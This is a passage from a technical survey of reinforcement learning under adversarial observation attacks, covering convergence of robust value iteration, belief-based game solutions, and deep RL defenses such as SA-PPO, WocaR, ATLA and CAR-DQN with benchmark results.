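The first CAR sweep turns a table of zeros into the reward table. The agent then prefers $a_1$ when it sees $s_1$ and $a_2$ when it sees $s_2$, because those entries are 0.5 and the others are 0. The attacker swaps the two observations, so the agent gets no reward in either state, and the next sweep returns the same table. The iteration has converged to a policy whose worst-case value is 0 from both states. The reward table and $Q^*$ are both fixed points, and which one the sweeps reach depends on the starting table.

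Starting near $Q^*$ avoids the problem. The smallest gap between the best and second-best action is 0.4, so if every entry is within 0.2 of $Q^*$, the agent prefers $a_1$ on both displays, and each further sweep shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. One can therefore run ordinary value iteration first and then apply the CAR operator, although by then the ordinary policy is already the robust one. Sun and Zheng found it helped to start their deep-learning version from a model trained without attacks.

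### How rare are the excluded attacks?

The restriction removes exactly the attacks that make an optimal agent choose a wrong action. Li and colleagues argue that little is lost, because few states have a permitted display with a different best action. By their Theorem 2, each such state lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a point where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes. If $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can't change without a tie in between.

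A corollary puts the volume of the exceptional states at about $\epsilon^d$ in a $d$-dimensional state space. It assumes that $Q^*$ is continuous and that ties occur at only finitely many points, each surrounded by a small ball of volume proportional to $\epsilon^d$. But a tie between two actions is a single equation, $Q^*(s,a_1)=Q^*(s,a_2)$, whose solutions usually form a surface of dimension $d-1$. The states within $\epsilon$ of such a surface have a volume of order $\epsilon$, whatever the dimension. For example, if a flat boundary parallel to two faces cuts a unit cube in half, the exceptional states fill a fraction $2\epsilon$ of the cube, or 2% at $\epsilon=0.01$. A ball of radius 0.01 fills about 0.0004% of a three-dimensional unit cube.

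In two or more dimensions, finitely many points can't separate one region of a cube from another. If ties occurred only at such points and $Q^*$ were continuous, a single action would be best everywhere else, and the agent would hardly need to observe anything. In one dimension the two estimates agree. In Li and colleagues' example, the states lie on a line, one action is best to the left of zero and another to the right, and the exceptional states have total length $2\epsilon$.

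When the attacker may change every coordinate by $\epsilon$, exceptional states can be more common in high dimension. Suppose the best action depends on whether the average of $d$ coordinates exceeds 1/2, and states are spread evenly over the unit cube. The attacker can shift the average by $\epsilon$, while its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{12d}$. With 10,000 coordinates and $\epsilon=0.01$, more than 99.9% of states are exceptional. Real images are not spread evenly over a cube, but the example shows that a large $d$ does not by itself make exceptional states rare.

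The paper's case for rarity also rests on the nature of real tasks. In smooth control problems that follow physical laws, $Q^*$ is continuous, and in many tasks with sparse rewards it is continuous almost everywhere. The paper treats exact ties as nearly absent in complex tasks. It includes screens from the Atari games Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which an attack fools a trained network, although the ball or the cars are still visibly moving in the same direction and the best action is unchanged. This is persuasive for small pixel changes. Sun and Zheng make the related point that altering pixels in Pong mostly produces screens that could never occur in the game.

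By contrast, in their continuous gridworld, where an agent looks for gold and must avoid a bomb, most perturbed positions are valid positions, so an attack can change what the observation means. An undefended agent's average reward fell from 156.5 to −53 under a gradient-based attack of radius 0.5.

An agent may also visit the exceptional states often even when their volume is small. For example, a good pole-balancing controller pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans, and it keeps the pole nearly upright, close to the boundary between the two actions. If $Q^*$ is smooth, a wrong push there loses little value, at most $2\epsilon L$ per step. If $Q^*$ is discontinuous, as it may be at the edge of a cliff, one wrong action can lose almost all of the value.

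The restriction is far stronger for continuous actions. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, so neighbouring states can share a best action. In many robot-control tasks, the best force varies smoothly with the state, and almost any change in the observation changes it slightly. Requiring the best action to stay the same would then rule out nearly every attack.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested whether the promised alignment appears in such tasks. They trained simulated robots with a standard method and again against the strongest attacker they could find, then ran six attacks on each version. The table gives average returns.

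| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3081 | 79 | 2101 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 336 | 2095 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | −213 | 1412 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | −3107 | 1709 | 1648 |

Adversarial training protected the robots but reduced their return without an attack by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to the optimization. Both methods follow gradients and can stop at policies that no small change improves, and there are more such policies when the attacker is strong. They also prove that this can happen within an intrinsic SA-MDP. The experiments can't establish that optimization is the whole explanation, because the attackers could show any observation within a fixed radius, including ones that call for a different action. Part of the lost return may come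 from guarding against attacks that the intrinsic model excludes.

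## Does remembering past observations restore convergence?

Remembering past observations and actions restores convergence at every discount factor below 1. The cycles and wrong fixed points found so far arise because an agent without memory must follow the same rule whenever it sees a given observation, whatever happened before. With memory, however, value iteration must store a value for every probability distribution over the true states, not just one for every state.

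McMahan and colleagues point out that, in general, the best defence against observation attacks depends on the history, and that the attacker's best response then does too.

### One remembered action

In the switching example, $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$ and $a_2$ to $s_2$, so an agent that remembers its last action knows its current state. Suppose it starts in either state with equal probability, and the attacker gives nothing away by always showing $s_1$. The first reward is then 0.5 on average, whatever the agent does. From the second step on, the agent switches every time and earns

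$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

in total. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 9.5, compared with 5 for the best memoryless policy. No attack can reduce it, because the agent doesn't use the displays.

Even with memory, no policy is best from every starting state. An agent that begins with $a_2$ gets 10 from $s_1$ and 9 from $s_2$, and one that begins with $a_1$ gets the reverse. Tossing a coin for the first action gives 9.5 on average from both. The conflict now affects only the first reward, and dynamic programming can resolve it if it is given the probabilities of the starting states.

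### From states to beliefs

A belief $b$ is a probability distribution over the true states, given everything the agent has observed and done. When the attack is fixed and known, the agent faces an ordinary partially observable MDP, and its belief contains all the information it needs to act well. The belief can therefore replace the state in the Bellman equation.

When actions can lead to the wrong state, the best action depends on how probable each state is. Suppose that this happens with probability 0.1 for each action in the switching example. After playing $a_1$, the agent is in $s_1$ with probability 0.9. If the displays reveal nothing, it should play $a_2$ next, which changes the state with probability $0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both starting states equally likely, alternating the two actions has value $0.5+0.9\cdot8.2=7.88$, while the best memoryless policy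 still has value only 5.

Without slips, the value of a belief in the switching example is

$$V(b)=\max\{b(s_1),b(s_2)\}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This function consists of two straight lines, one for each first action, and is lowest at the even belief. Value functions over beliefs are convex in general because information about the state can only help the agent.

### The game at each belief

An attacker who adapts to the agent complicates the belief update, because the new belief depends on the attacker's strategy, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent considers both states equally likely and sees $s_1$. The state is $s_1$ if the attacker tells the truth and $s_2$ if the attacker swaps the labels. If the attacker always shows $s_1$, both states remain equally likely.

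Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2023) handle this in *Solving zero-sum one-sided partially observable stochastic games* by solving a small game at every belief. In a one-sided game, one player sees everything while the other sees only its own actions and a stream of observations. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

For an observation attack, the game at belief $b$ runs as follows. The attacker chooses a rule $\sigma(z\mid s)$, the probability of showing $z$ in true state $s$, using only displays in $B(s)$. The agent chooses a rule $x(a\mid z)$. If the agent sees $z$ and plays $a$, the belief about the next state is

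$$b_{z,a}(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,\sigma(z\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_s b(s)\,\sigma(z\mid s)},$$

and one sweep computes

$$(HV)(b)=\max_x\min_\sigma\sum_{s,z,a}b(s)\,\sigma(z\mid s)\,x(a\mid z)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(b_{z,a})\big].$$

$H$ contracts by $\gamma$ for the same reason as the max-min update in robust MDPs. Once $b$, $x$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, the rewards, probabilities and next beliefs do not depend on the value function. $H$ therefore has a unique fixed point, which Horák and colleagues show is the value of the game.

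$H$ records the quantity that the agent maximizes, whereas pessimistic Q-iteration does not. Switching between two almost equally good rules therefore hardly affects the result. The agent can follow the rules chosen at different beliefs because it can use a separate rule after each history.

In the switching example without slips, $k$ sweeps starting from zero give a value of $10(1-0.9^k)$ for a known state and 0.5 less for the even belief. These values converge to 10 and 9.5, whereas pessimistic Q-iteration keeps cycling.

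### Does the model cover an attacker who chooses the display?

The model of Horák and colleagues doesn't quite match an observation attack, because both players in their game move simultaneously, and the observation $o$ and next state $s'$ are then drawn from a fixed probability table $T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$. In an SA-MDP, the attacker sees the new state before choosing which observation to show the agent, and the agent sees that observation before it acts.

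Splitting each step into two halves removes the mismatch. Only the attacker's action counts in the first half, where it chooses the display the agent observes, and only the agent's action counts in the second, where it produces the reward and the next state. If an attacker picks a display outside $B(s)$, the table can replace it with a fixed permitted one. Each half-step has discount factor $\sqrt\gamma$, about 0.949 at $\gamma=0.9$, and rewards are multiplied by $1/\sqrt\gamma$ to compensate for the extra half-step. Two half-steps then contract by $\gamma$. McMahan and colleagues use the same technique for the defender's problem, with five sub-moves per step.

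Horák and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't see its rewards while playing. If it does see them, they should be included in its observations, since they may reveal the state.

Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study a turn-based game that is closer to an observation attack, because the uninformed player sees the informed player's actions. The main difficulty over several stages is information leakage, where a public action that helps now can reveal something the opponent uses later. An attacker's display can leak information in the same way. An attacker who always swaps the labels does great damage to a trusting agent but reveals the true state to an agent who expects the swap. The minimum over $\sigma$ accounts for both the damage and the leakage.

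### Acting without knowing the belief

The fixed point gives the value of the game, but an agent that computes its belief and plays the best action for it can still be exploited. Horák and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player hides a coin heads up or tails up and the other guesses. If the first player randomizes evenly, every guess wins half the time, so "always guess heads" looks optimal, even though it always loses to an opponent who hides tails.

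The first step of the switching example has the same problem. If the two states start out equally likely, an attacker who shows a random label leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and both actions are worth 9.5. An agent that breaks the tie using the displayed label might play $a_2$ when it sees $s_1$ and $a_1$ when it sees $s_2$. An attacker who swaps the labels then takes away the first reward, reducing the total to 9.

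To be safe, the agent must choose its rule for all displays together, as the maximum over $x$ does, and then track what it has guaranteed in each true state. Starting with $a_1$ guarantees $(9,10)$ from $s_1$ and $s_2$ respectively, starting with $a_2$ guarantees $(10,9)$, and the coin toss guarantees $(9.5,9.5)$ without any assumption about the attack.

### Bounding the error by search

A computer can't sweep over infinitely many beliefs, so heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) updates only those that matter for a given starting belief. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček first adapted it to one-sided games in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

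The lower bound comes from plans the agent could follow. Each plan guarantees some value in every true state, and averaging these values under a belief gives a linear function of the belief. The lower bound at each belief is the largest value among these functions. For the upper bound, the algorithm stores values at selected beliefs and interpolates between them, which is valid because the value function is convex. Improving either bound at one belief requires solving a linear program.

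Each search starts from the initial belief and looks ahead, with the agent playing according to the upper bound and the attacker according to the lower one. It follows the action and observation that contribute most to the remaining gap between the bounds, then updates the bounds on the way back. A gap $t$ steps ahead is discounted by $\gamma^t$ at the start, so for a final error of $\varepsilon$ the search can stop once the gap is below roughly $\varepsilon/\gamma^t$. Horák and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any desired accuracy in finite time.

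Suppose that in the switching example with $\gamma=0.9$, the lower bound starts at 5, the value of the coin toss, and the upper bound at 10, the value without an attack. A search must then extend 38 steps ahead to reach an error of 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bounds start at 50 and 100, and the search must extend 619 steps ahead for the same error. In larger games, each of these steps can branch. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* reports experiments on a pursuit game in which the original HSVI was not feasible with discount factors very close to 1.

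### Robust POMDPs and the order of moves

A robust POMDP is a partially observable MDP whose probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, lets an adversary choose the joint probability $p(t,z\mid s)$ of moving from $s$ to $t$ and then observing $z$, after the agent has picked its action $a$:

$$V(b)=\max_a\min_p\sum_s b(s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{t,z}p(t,z\mid s)\,V(b_{a,z})\Big].$$

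Here $b$ is the belief after the latest display, and $b_{a,z}$ is the belief after the next one. Osogami proves that the value function is convex if the sets of probabilities are convex, and that the sweeps converge uniformly when $\gamma<1$.

Observation attacks fit this model. The adversary may choose any joint distribution that keeps the original transition probabilities and uses only displays in $B(t)$, and these distributions form a convex set. Adding a dummy first step lets the adversary choose the initial display too.

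To act, Osogami's agent updates its belief as if the adversary had chosen the worst-case $p$, and then plays the best single action. It therefore has the matching-pennies problem. If the adversary can influence how the coin lands, the equation gives the correct value of one half, but an agent that breaks the tie between heads and tails by choosing heads can lose every time.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the outcome in such models also depends on who moves first. In one example, the adversary chooses a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, where a high $p$ favours action $a$ and a low $p$ favours action $b$. If the adversary sees the agent's action first, it picks the extreme that is worse for that action, and the agent gets 30. If it must choose $p$ first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent gets 150.

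A version of the switching example in which the adversary also chooses the starting state shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If the adversary chooses before the agent's first action, the coin toss guarantees an expected return of 9.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. If it chooses after seeing that action, it always prevents the first reward, and the agent's return is 9.

The agent's value also depends on how long the adversary's choices remain in force, which Bovy and colleagues call "stickiness". In another of their examples, the agent gets $66\frac23$ if the adversary must fix its probabilities at the start and $65\frac12$ if it may choose again at every step. An agent with memory can learn a fixed choice from experience. In sa-rectangular robust MDPs, the two cases give the same value because memoryless policies are optimal and the adversary gains nothing from varying its choice.

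In the version with slips, suppose the attacker may only keep both labels or swap them. If the attacker must decide once, the agent can work out the choice, because the state after $a_1$ is $s_1$ 90% of the time. The agent can then infer the true state from every display, and it earns 0.9 per step in the long run. If the attacker can toss a new coin at every step, the agent learns nothing from the displays and earns 0.82. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attack is a fixed function of the state. This assumption is harmless when they evaluate memoryless policies, but it could overstate what an agent with memory can guarantee.

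Bovy and colleagues classify Osogami's method as one in which the agent moves first and the adversary can always choose again. They find that a 2018 method by Soroush Saghafian assumes a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the problem in which the adversary may choose again. They prove that an equilibrium exists over a finite number of steps even if the adversary doesn't see everything, and leave the discounted infinite-horizon case open. If the adversary sees everything, the contraction of $H$ already establishes the value.

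### Sets instead of probabilities

Sun and Zheng use a cheaper kind of belief, which records only the true states that are still possible. If $M_t$ is the current set and the agent plays $a_t$ and then sees $z_{t+1}$, the new set is

$$M_{t+1}=\{s':P(s'\mid s,a_t)>0\text{ for some }s\in M_t\}\cap B^{-1}(z_{t+1}).$$

The agent then picks the action with the best worst case over $M_{t+1}$, instead of over everything that the display could hide.

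This update doesn't require knowing the attacker's strategy. If the transition model and the perturbation sets are correct, it never rules out the true state. In the switching example without slips, the set shrinks to a single state after one action, so the agent knows as much as it would with a full belief.

But the set contains no probabilities, so even a slip probability of one in a million keeps both states in it forever. Pessimistic Q-iteration over this set then cycles just as it does without memory. Sun and Zheng prove their bound for pessimistic Q-iteration without a history-based belief.

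An update that stores one value per set does converge. The following one is an original construction. Let $M_z=M\cap B^{-1}(z)$, and let $R(M_z,a)$ contain every state that $a$ can reach from $M_z$. Then apply

$$W(M)\leftarrow\min_z\max_x\min_{s\in M_z}\sum_a x(a)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma W(R(M_z,a))\big],$$

where $z$ ranges over the displays for which $M_z$ isn't empty. This update contracts by $\gamma$, and its fixed point never overestimates what the resulting policy guarantees, for the same reasons as in the memoryless update with extra pessimism. The minimum over $z$ also covers an attacker who picks displays to keep the set large. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the agent's belief.

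The table compares guaranteed values from an even start at $\gamma=0.9$.

| Agent | No slips | 10% slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best memoryless policy | 5 | 5 |
| Value iteration over sets | 9.5 | 5 |
| Value iteration over beliefs | 9.5 | 7.88 |

Tracking sets also corrects much of the underestimation in the memoryless update that uses the worst case to both choose and evaluate actions. In the variant where both actions lead to $s_2$, that update gave a value of 1.82. With set tracking, the agent knows after one step that it is in $s_2$, and the estimate from an unknown start rises to 9.18.

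Even tracking sets can take too much computation. Ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 20 states have more than a million, although many may never occur. Sun and Zheng consider the exact intersection infeasible in continuous, high-dimensional spaces. They instead train a recurrent neural network on histories produced by a random agent and a random attacker, and use several of its predictions of the true state as the set. This set can leave out the true state, so the guarantee of the exact update no longer applies.

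### The price of exactness

Beliefs form a continuous space whose dimension grows with the number of states. A grid that divides probabilities into steps of 0.1 has 92,378 points for 10 states and about 20 million for 20 states.

Storing linear functions instead of grid points avoids this problem, but the number of functions can grow rapidly. In an ordinary POMDP with 2 actions and 2 observations, an exact sweep that starts with $n$ linear functions can generate $2n^2$ new ones. Five sweeps starting from one function can generate up to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and 2.1 billion functions, unless the algorithm discards those that are never the largest. Osogami notes that the robust version may need infinitely many functions even after finitely many sweeps, and therefore computes a lower bound from selected beliefs. Using this method, HSVI found a robust policy in 24 seconds for a small maze problem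 where the probability of a wrong observation was uncertain.

Richer models require still more computation. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extends HSVI to agents that perceive continuous states through a neural network. Computing with beliefs then requires integrals, and the algorithm must compute which regions of the state space produce each network output. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the method to games in which neither player sees everything. This would cover an attacker who doesn't know the true state or can't see what the agent does.

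No algorithm can avoid these computational demands in general. Even a known, fixed attack turns the agent's problem into a POMDP. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. For an unlimited number of steps, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy exceeds a given value, even with discounting. Approximation to a fixed accuracy remains possible at any $\gamma<1$, because rewards far enough in the future have a negligible effect on the total. The contraction keeps the number of sweeps small, but the computation needed for a single sweep can grow exponentially.

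## Which guarantees carry over to deep reinforcement learning?

None of the deep learning methods below comes with a proof that training converges to the best policy under observation attacks. The contraction theorem still holds for a fixed policy, but training keeps changing the policy. Bounds on the loss from an attack carry over because they hold for any policy. Certificates can also guarantee, with high probability, a minimum return for a trained network.

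### What networks and samples change

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the value table with a neural network and the known transition probabilities with samples. It usually changes the policy long before evaluation of the previous policy has converged, so the evaluation operator keeps changing during training.

For a fixed policy, approximation adds a limited amount of error if the network fits well everywhere, because contraction bounds how much the errors can accumulate. But training reduces the average error on the collected data, and an attacker can look for inputs where the error is still large.

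In Theorem 10 of their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues construct a problem in which a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ on average and give the right action in almost every state when observations are unperturbed. Yet in almost every state, the adversary can make the agent take a wrong action with a permitted perturbation. If the Q-function is close to $Q^*$ at every state-action pair, only a small region of states in the same problem is vulnerable.

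For example, suppose the states fill a line of length 2, and the network prefers the wrong action only in 100 tiny intervals, spaced 0.02 apart and each a millionth wide. An agent at a random point errs with probability 1 in 20,000. An attacker who can shift the observation by slightly more than 0.01 can always move it into one of these intervals.

The same problem affects the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-function and its own update, which deep Q-networks (DQNs) learn to reduce. If this error is small in every entry, the Q-function is close to $Q^*$, as in the stopping rule for value iteration. Li and colleagues prove that a small average error does not generally guarantee this. Weighting the errors by how often the agent visits each state makes rare states count even less.

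The search for the worst perturbed observation is approximate too. A gradient search can miss it and overestimate the worst-case value. Convex relaxation avoids this by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. However, these bounds may include outputs that no single perturbed observation produces, which makes the estimate too low.

### Smoothness penalties

Zhang and colleagues turned their bound on the loss from an attack into a training method in 2020. An attack does little damage to a policy that acts almost the same way on every permitted display, so they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

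$$\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{z\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. SA-PPO adds this penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy network in small steps, and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for $D$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. SA-DQN needs a different penalty because a greedy agent either changes its action or doesn't. Its penalty stops shrinking once the preferred action leads by a set margin on every permitted display.

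The bound is a theorem, but the training method departs from it. A tuned weight replaces the theorem's constant, and an average over visited states replaces the maximum over all states. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, justify the second change. They prove that an attack lowers the return by at most

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{z\in B(s)}D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big],$$

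where $R$ is the largest absolute reward and $s$ ranges over the states that the unattacked agent visits. Their proof uses the corrected constant.

Later tests of these older methods gave mixed results. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, a PPO agent for the simulated robot Ant scored 5628 without an attack and −404 under the strongest attack tested. With the smoothness penalty, it scored 5543 without an attack and 3196 under the strongest one. On Walker2d, however, the penalized agent's score fell from 4323 to 281 under attack.

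A smoothness penalty also treats errors the same regardless of how harmful they are. The same paper gives the example of an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog, the wide bridge may be safer. The penalty discourages sudden changes of action but doesn't train the agent to take the wide bridge.

### Robustness as a constraint

Andam and colleagues also derive bounds that combine the smoothness penalty with two other training methods. One of these, Radial, trains the policy against the worst action probabilities that convex relaxation allows. The first part of its bound adds up the losses that the attacker's actions would cause in the states that the unattacked agent visits. The second part is a smoothness penalty that accounts for the attack leading the agent to other states. For the policy that always switches in the switching example at $\gamma=0.9$,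 the first part is 10, which is exactly the loss from the worst attack, and the second part adds 180.

The bound for the other method, WocaR, explains less than it seems to. WocaR favours actions with a high worst-case advantage $A_{\text{wc}}$, the amount by which an action beats the attacked policy's average. If $G$ is the loss from the attack and $D$ the average total variation distance, the theorem states

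$$G\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E[A_{\text{wc}}]+\frac{4R}{(1-\gamma)^2}D.$$

The first term on the right is $-G$, by a standard identity for the difference in value between two policies. Moving this term to the left and dividing by 2 gives the smoothness bound again, so the theorem doesn't explain why the WocaR term should help.

Andam and colleagues then replace the fixed weight $\lambda$ with one that adapts. Their method, Robustness as a Constraint (RaC), maximizes the unattacked return while limiting the loss under attack to a chosen fraction $\eta$ of that return. The weight rises when an upper bound on the loss exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. RaC-SA uses the smoothness bound as this upper bound, and RaC-Radial uses the Radial bound.

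These constraints can be very strict. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.2$, the smoothness bound allows an average total variation distance of at most $\eta(1-\gamma)/2=0.001$, even for an agent that earns the maximum reward at every step. In practice the algorithm estimates the constants from recent data, rescales the gradients, and drops the terms for the difference between successive policies. Andam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a new policy that satisfies the constraint without these terms can violate the full constraint.

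In five of six combinations of method and task, the best agent lost a larger fraction of its score than the limit $\eta$ allowed. RaC-SA on Hopper, for example, lost 53% with a limit of 20%. The exception was RaC-SA on HalfCheetah, which lost 4% with a limit of 50%. The scores are totals per episode, while the constraint covers discounted returns, so this is not an exact test of the constraint. But it shows that training with a 20% limit doesn't guarantee that the agent will lose at most 20% of its score in use.

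### Learned worst-case critics

WocaR, introduced by Liang, Sun and colleagues in 2022, trains a second network to estimate the value of actions under attack. Such a value network is called a critic. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, its target is

$$(T_{\text{wc}}^\pi Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{b\in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',b),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)$ contains the actions that $\pi$ takes on the displays permitted in $s'$. This is worst-case evaluation written for Q-values, and it contracts by $\gamma$ because $\pi$, and therefore the set of actions, stays fixed.

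If the policy is random and $A_{\text{adv}}$ contains every action that the agent might draw, the attacker can effectively choose the result of the draw. The coin toss in the switching example then gets a value of 0 at $\gamma=0.9$, although it guarantees 5.

WocaR approximates the set by convex relaxation and searches it with 50 gradient steps. It trains this critic and the policy together, so the contraction theorem doesn't cover the whole procedure. The original method also adds a smoothness penalty that gives more weight to states where a bad action does more harm. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the published code leaves these weights out.

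The 2025 method of *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* softens the attacker instead. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The attacker pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed distribution $p(z\mid s)$ over displays. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the operator is

$$(T_\kappa^\pi Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\kappa\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log\sum_z p(z\mid s')e^{-F_Q(s',z)/\kappa},$$

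$$F_Q(s,z)=\sum_b\pi(b\mid z)Q(s,b)+h_\pi(z).$$

The term $h_\pi(z)$ is the bonus for varied actions, and $\kappa$ controls how soft the attacker is. The attacker shows the worst display as $\kappa$ approaches zero and draws displays from $p$ as $\kappa$ grows.

Raising every entry of $Q$ by $d$ raises every $F_Q$ by $d$ and the updated table by $\gamma d$. Raising some entries by less cannot increase the updated table by more. So two tables that differ by at most $d$ differ by at most $\gamma d$ after the update. Both tables must use the same $\pi(b\mid z)$ and the same bonus, so this proof also requires a fixed policy.

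Softening makes the estimate optimistic. In the switching example without the bonus, suppose the policy switches when it sees the true label and $p$ chooses either label with equal probability. At $\gamma=0.9$, the fixed point is 3.80 for $\kappa=1$ and 0.69 for $\kappa=0.1$, although the true worst-case value is 0.

The paper also has a policy improvement theorem for a fixed attack. It assumes that a single new policy meets the improvement condition in every true state, which may be impossible when two states share a display. Softening the attacker does not stop pessimistic Q-iteration from cycling in the switching example, because the agent plays the same action on both displays and the attacker therefore has no influence.

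The experiments tested VALT-SOFT, a soft version, and VALT-EPS, which mixes the worst display found with random ones. Each cell below gives the average score without an attack, then the lowest average score under any attack tested.

| Task | SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 |
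| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 |
| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 |

The new methods helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant, but the older penalty did better than either of them on Walker2d. Both VALT versions also included the smoothness penalty in every environment except Walker2d, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new operator.

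### Training against a learned attacker

Another approach trains the agent against an attacker that is itself trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA). First the attacker learns to minimize the return of a fixed agent, then the agent learns against a fixed attacker, and the process repeats.

With the agent fixed, the attacker has an ordinary MDP to solve. With the attacker fixed, the agent has one too, provided that no two true states share a display. Otherwise its problem is partially observable. But even exact solutions to both halves don't make the alternation converge, as the switching example shows:

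1. Without an attack, the agent learns to switch when it sees the true label.
2. The attacker learns to swap the labels, and the agent's return falls to 0.
3. The agent learns to reverse the labels and earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ again.
4. The attacker stops swapping them, and the return falls back to 0.

The agent then returns to its first policy, and the cycle repeats at every positive discount factor. If both starting states are equally likely, the game has an equilibrium in which the agent tosses a coin and the attacker always shows $s_1$, but the alternation never reaches it. Gradient training may behave differently because it moves in small steps, but no theorem for ATLA rules out such cycles.

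Training with the second learner also takes many steps. In the 2025 comparison, ATLA used 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, twice as many as PPO and ten times as many as VALT. With a smoothness penalty, ATLA scored 5082 without an attack and 3504 under the strongest attack.

Andam and colleagues avoid the extra data with Advis, which estimates the return under attack from ordinary episodes. It weights each episode by how much more or less likely its actions would be under attack:

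$$\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The numerator is the lowest probability that convex relaxation allows for an action if that action is better than average, and the highest if it is not. The paper describes the resulting estimates as unbiased (correct on average) or consistent (correct with enough data). That requires the numerators to add up to 1 over all actions, which is not guaranteed.

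Suppose three actions each have probability 1/3, and the attacker can change each probability by 0.1. If only one action is better than average, the numerators are 0.233, 0.433 and 0.433, which add up to 1.1. The average weight after 50 such steps is then about 117 instead of 1. Advis limits the problem by using short stretches of each episode and, in some versions, dividing by the sum of the weights. The resulting estimate can still be a useful training signal, but it is a biased estimate of the return of an actual attacked policy.

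### Deep versions of updates that do not contract

Sun and Zheng's error bound does not cover the two deep learning methods they built on pessimistic Q-iteration. BP-DQN predicts possible true states with their recurrent network. DP-DQN, which is for images, reconstructs possible true screens with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise.

Their 2024 paper reported large gains. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 15/255 of its range. They tested against PA-AD, a learned attack that first chooses a harmful action and then searches for an altered image that makes the agent take it. Under this attack, SA-DQN scored −20, WocaR-DQN scored −21, and DP-DQN-O, a version of DP-DQN, scored 19.3.

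The gridworld test evaluated worst-case action selection and the belief separately and together. With a perturbation radius of 0.5, choosing the action with the best worst case scored −71 without the belief, the belief alone scored 45.7, and the two together scored 176. Planning for the worst case helped only once the agent had used its history to rule out some states. The scores don't show whether the learned Q-function had converged.

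Li and colleagues developed CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO from their result about average errors. CAR-DQN trains the network to minimize an approximation of the largest Bellman error instead of the average, and CAR-PPO applies a similar idea to differences between action probabilities. However, even a perfect fit to $Q^*$ is guaranteed to be robust only in an intrinsic SA-MDP.

In four Atari games with five random seeds each, CAR-DQN's scores with and without an attack were nearly the same throughout training. The attack used ten gradient steps to find each harmful observation, so it may not have been the strongest possible. In the separate 2025 robot experiments, a standard PPO agent on HalfCheetah scored 3447 under a gradient attack but −128 under a learned attacker.

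### Stable training and fragile policies

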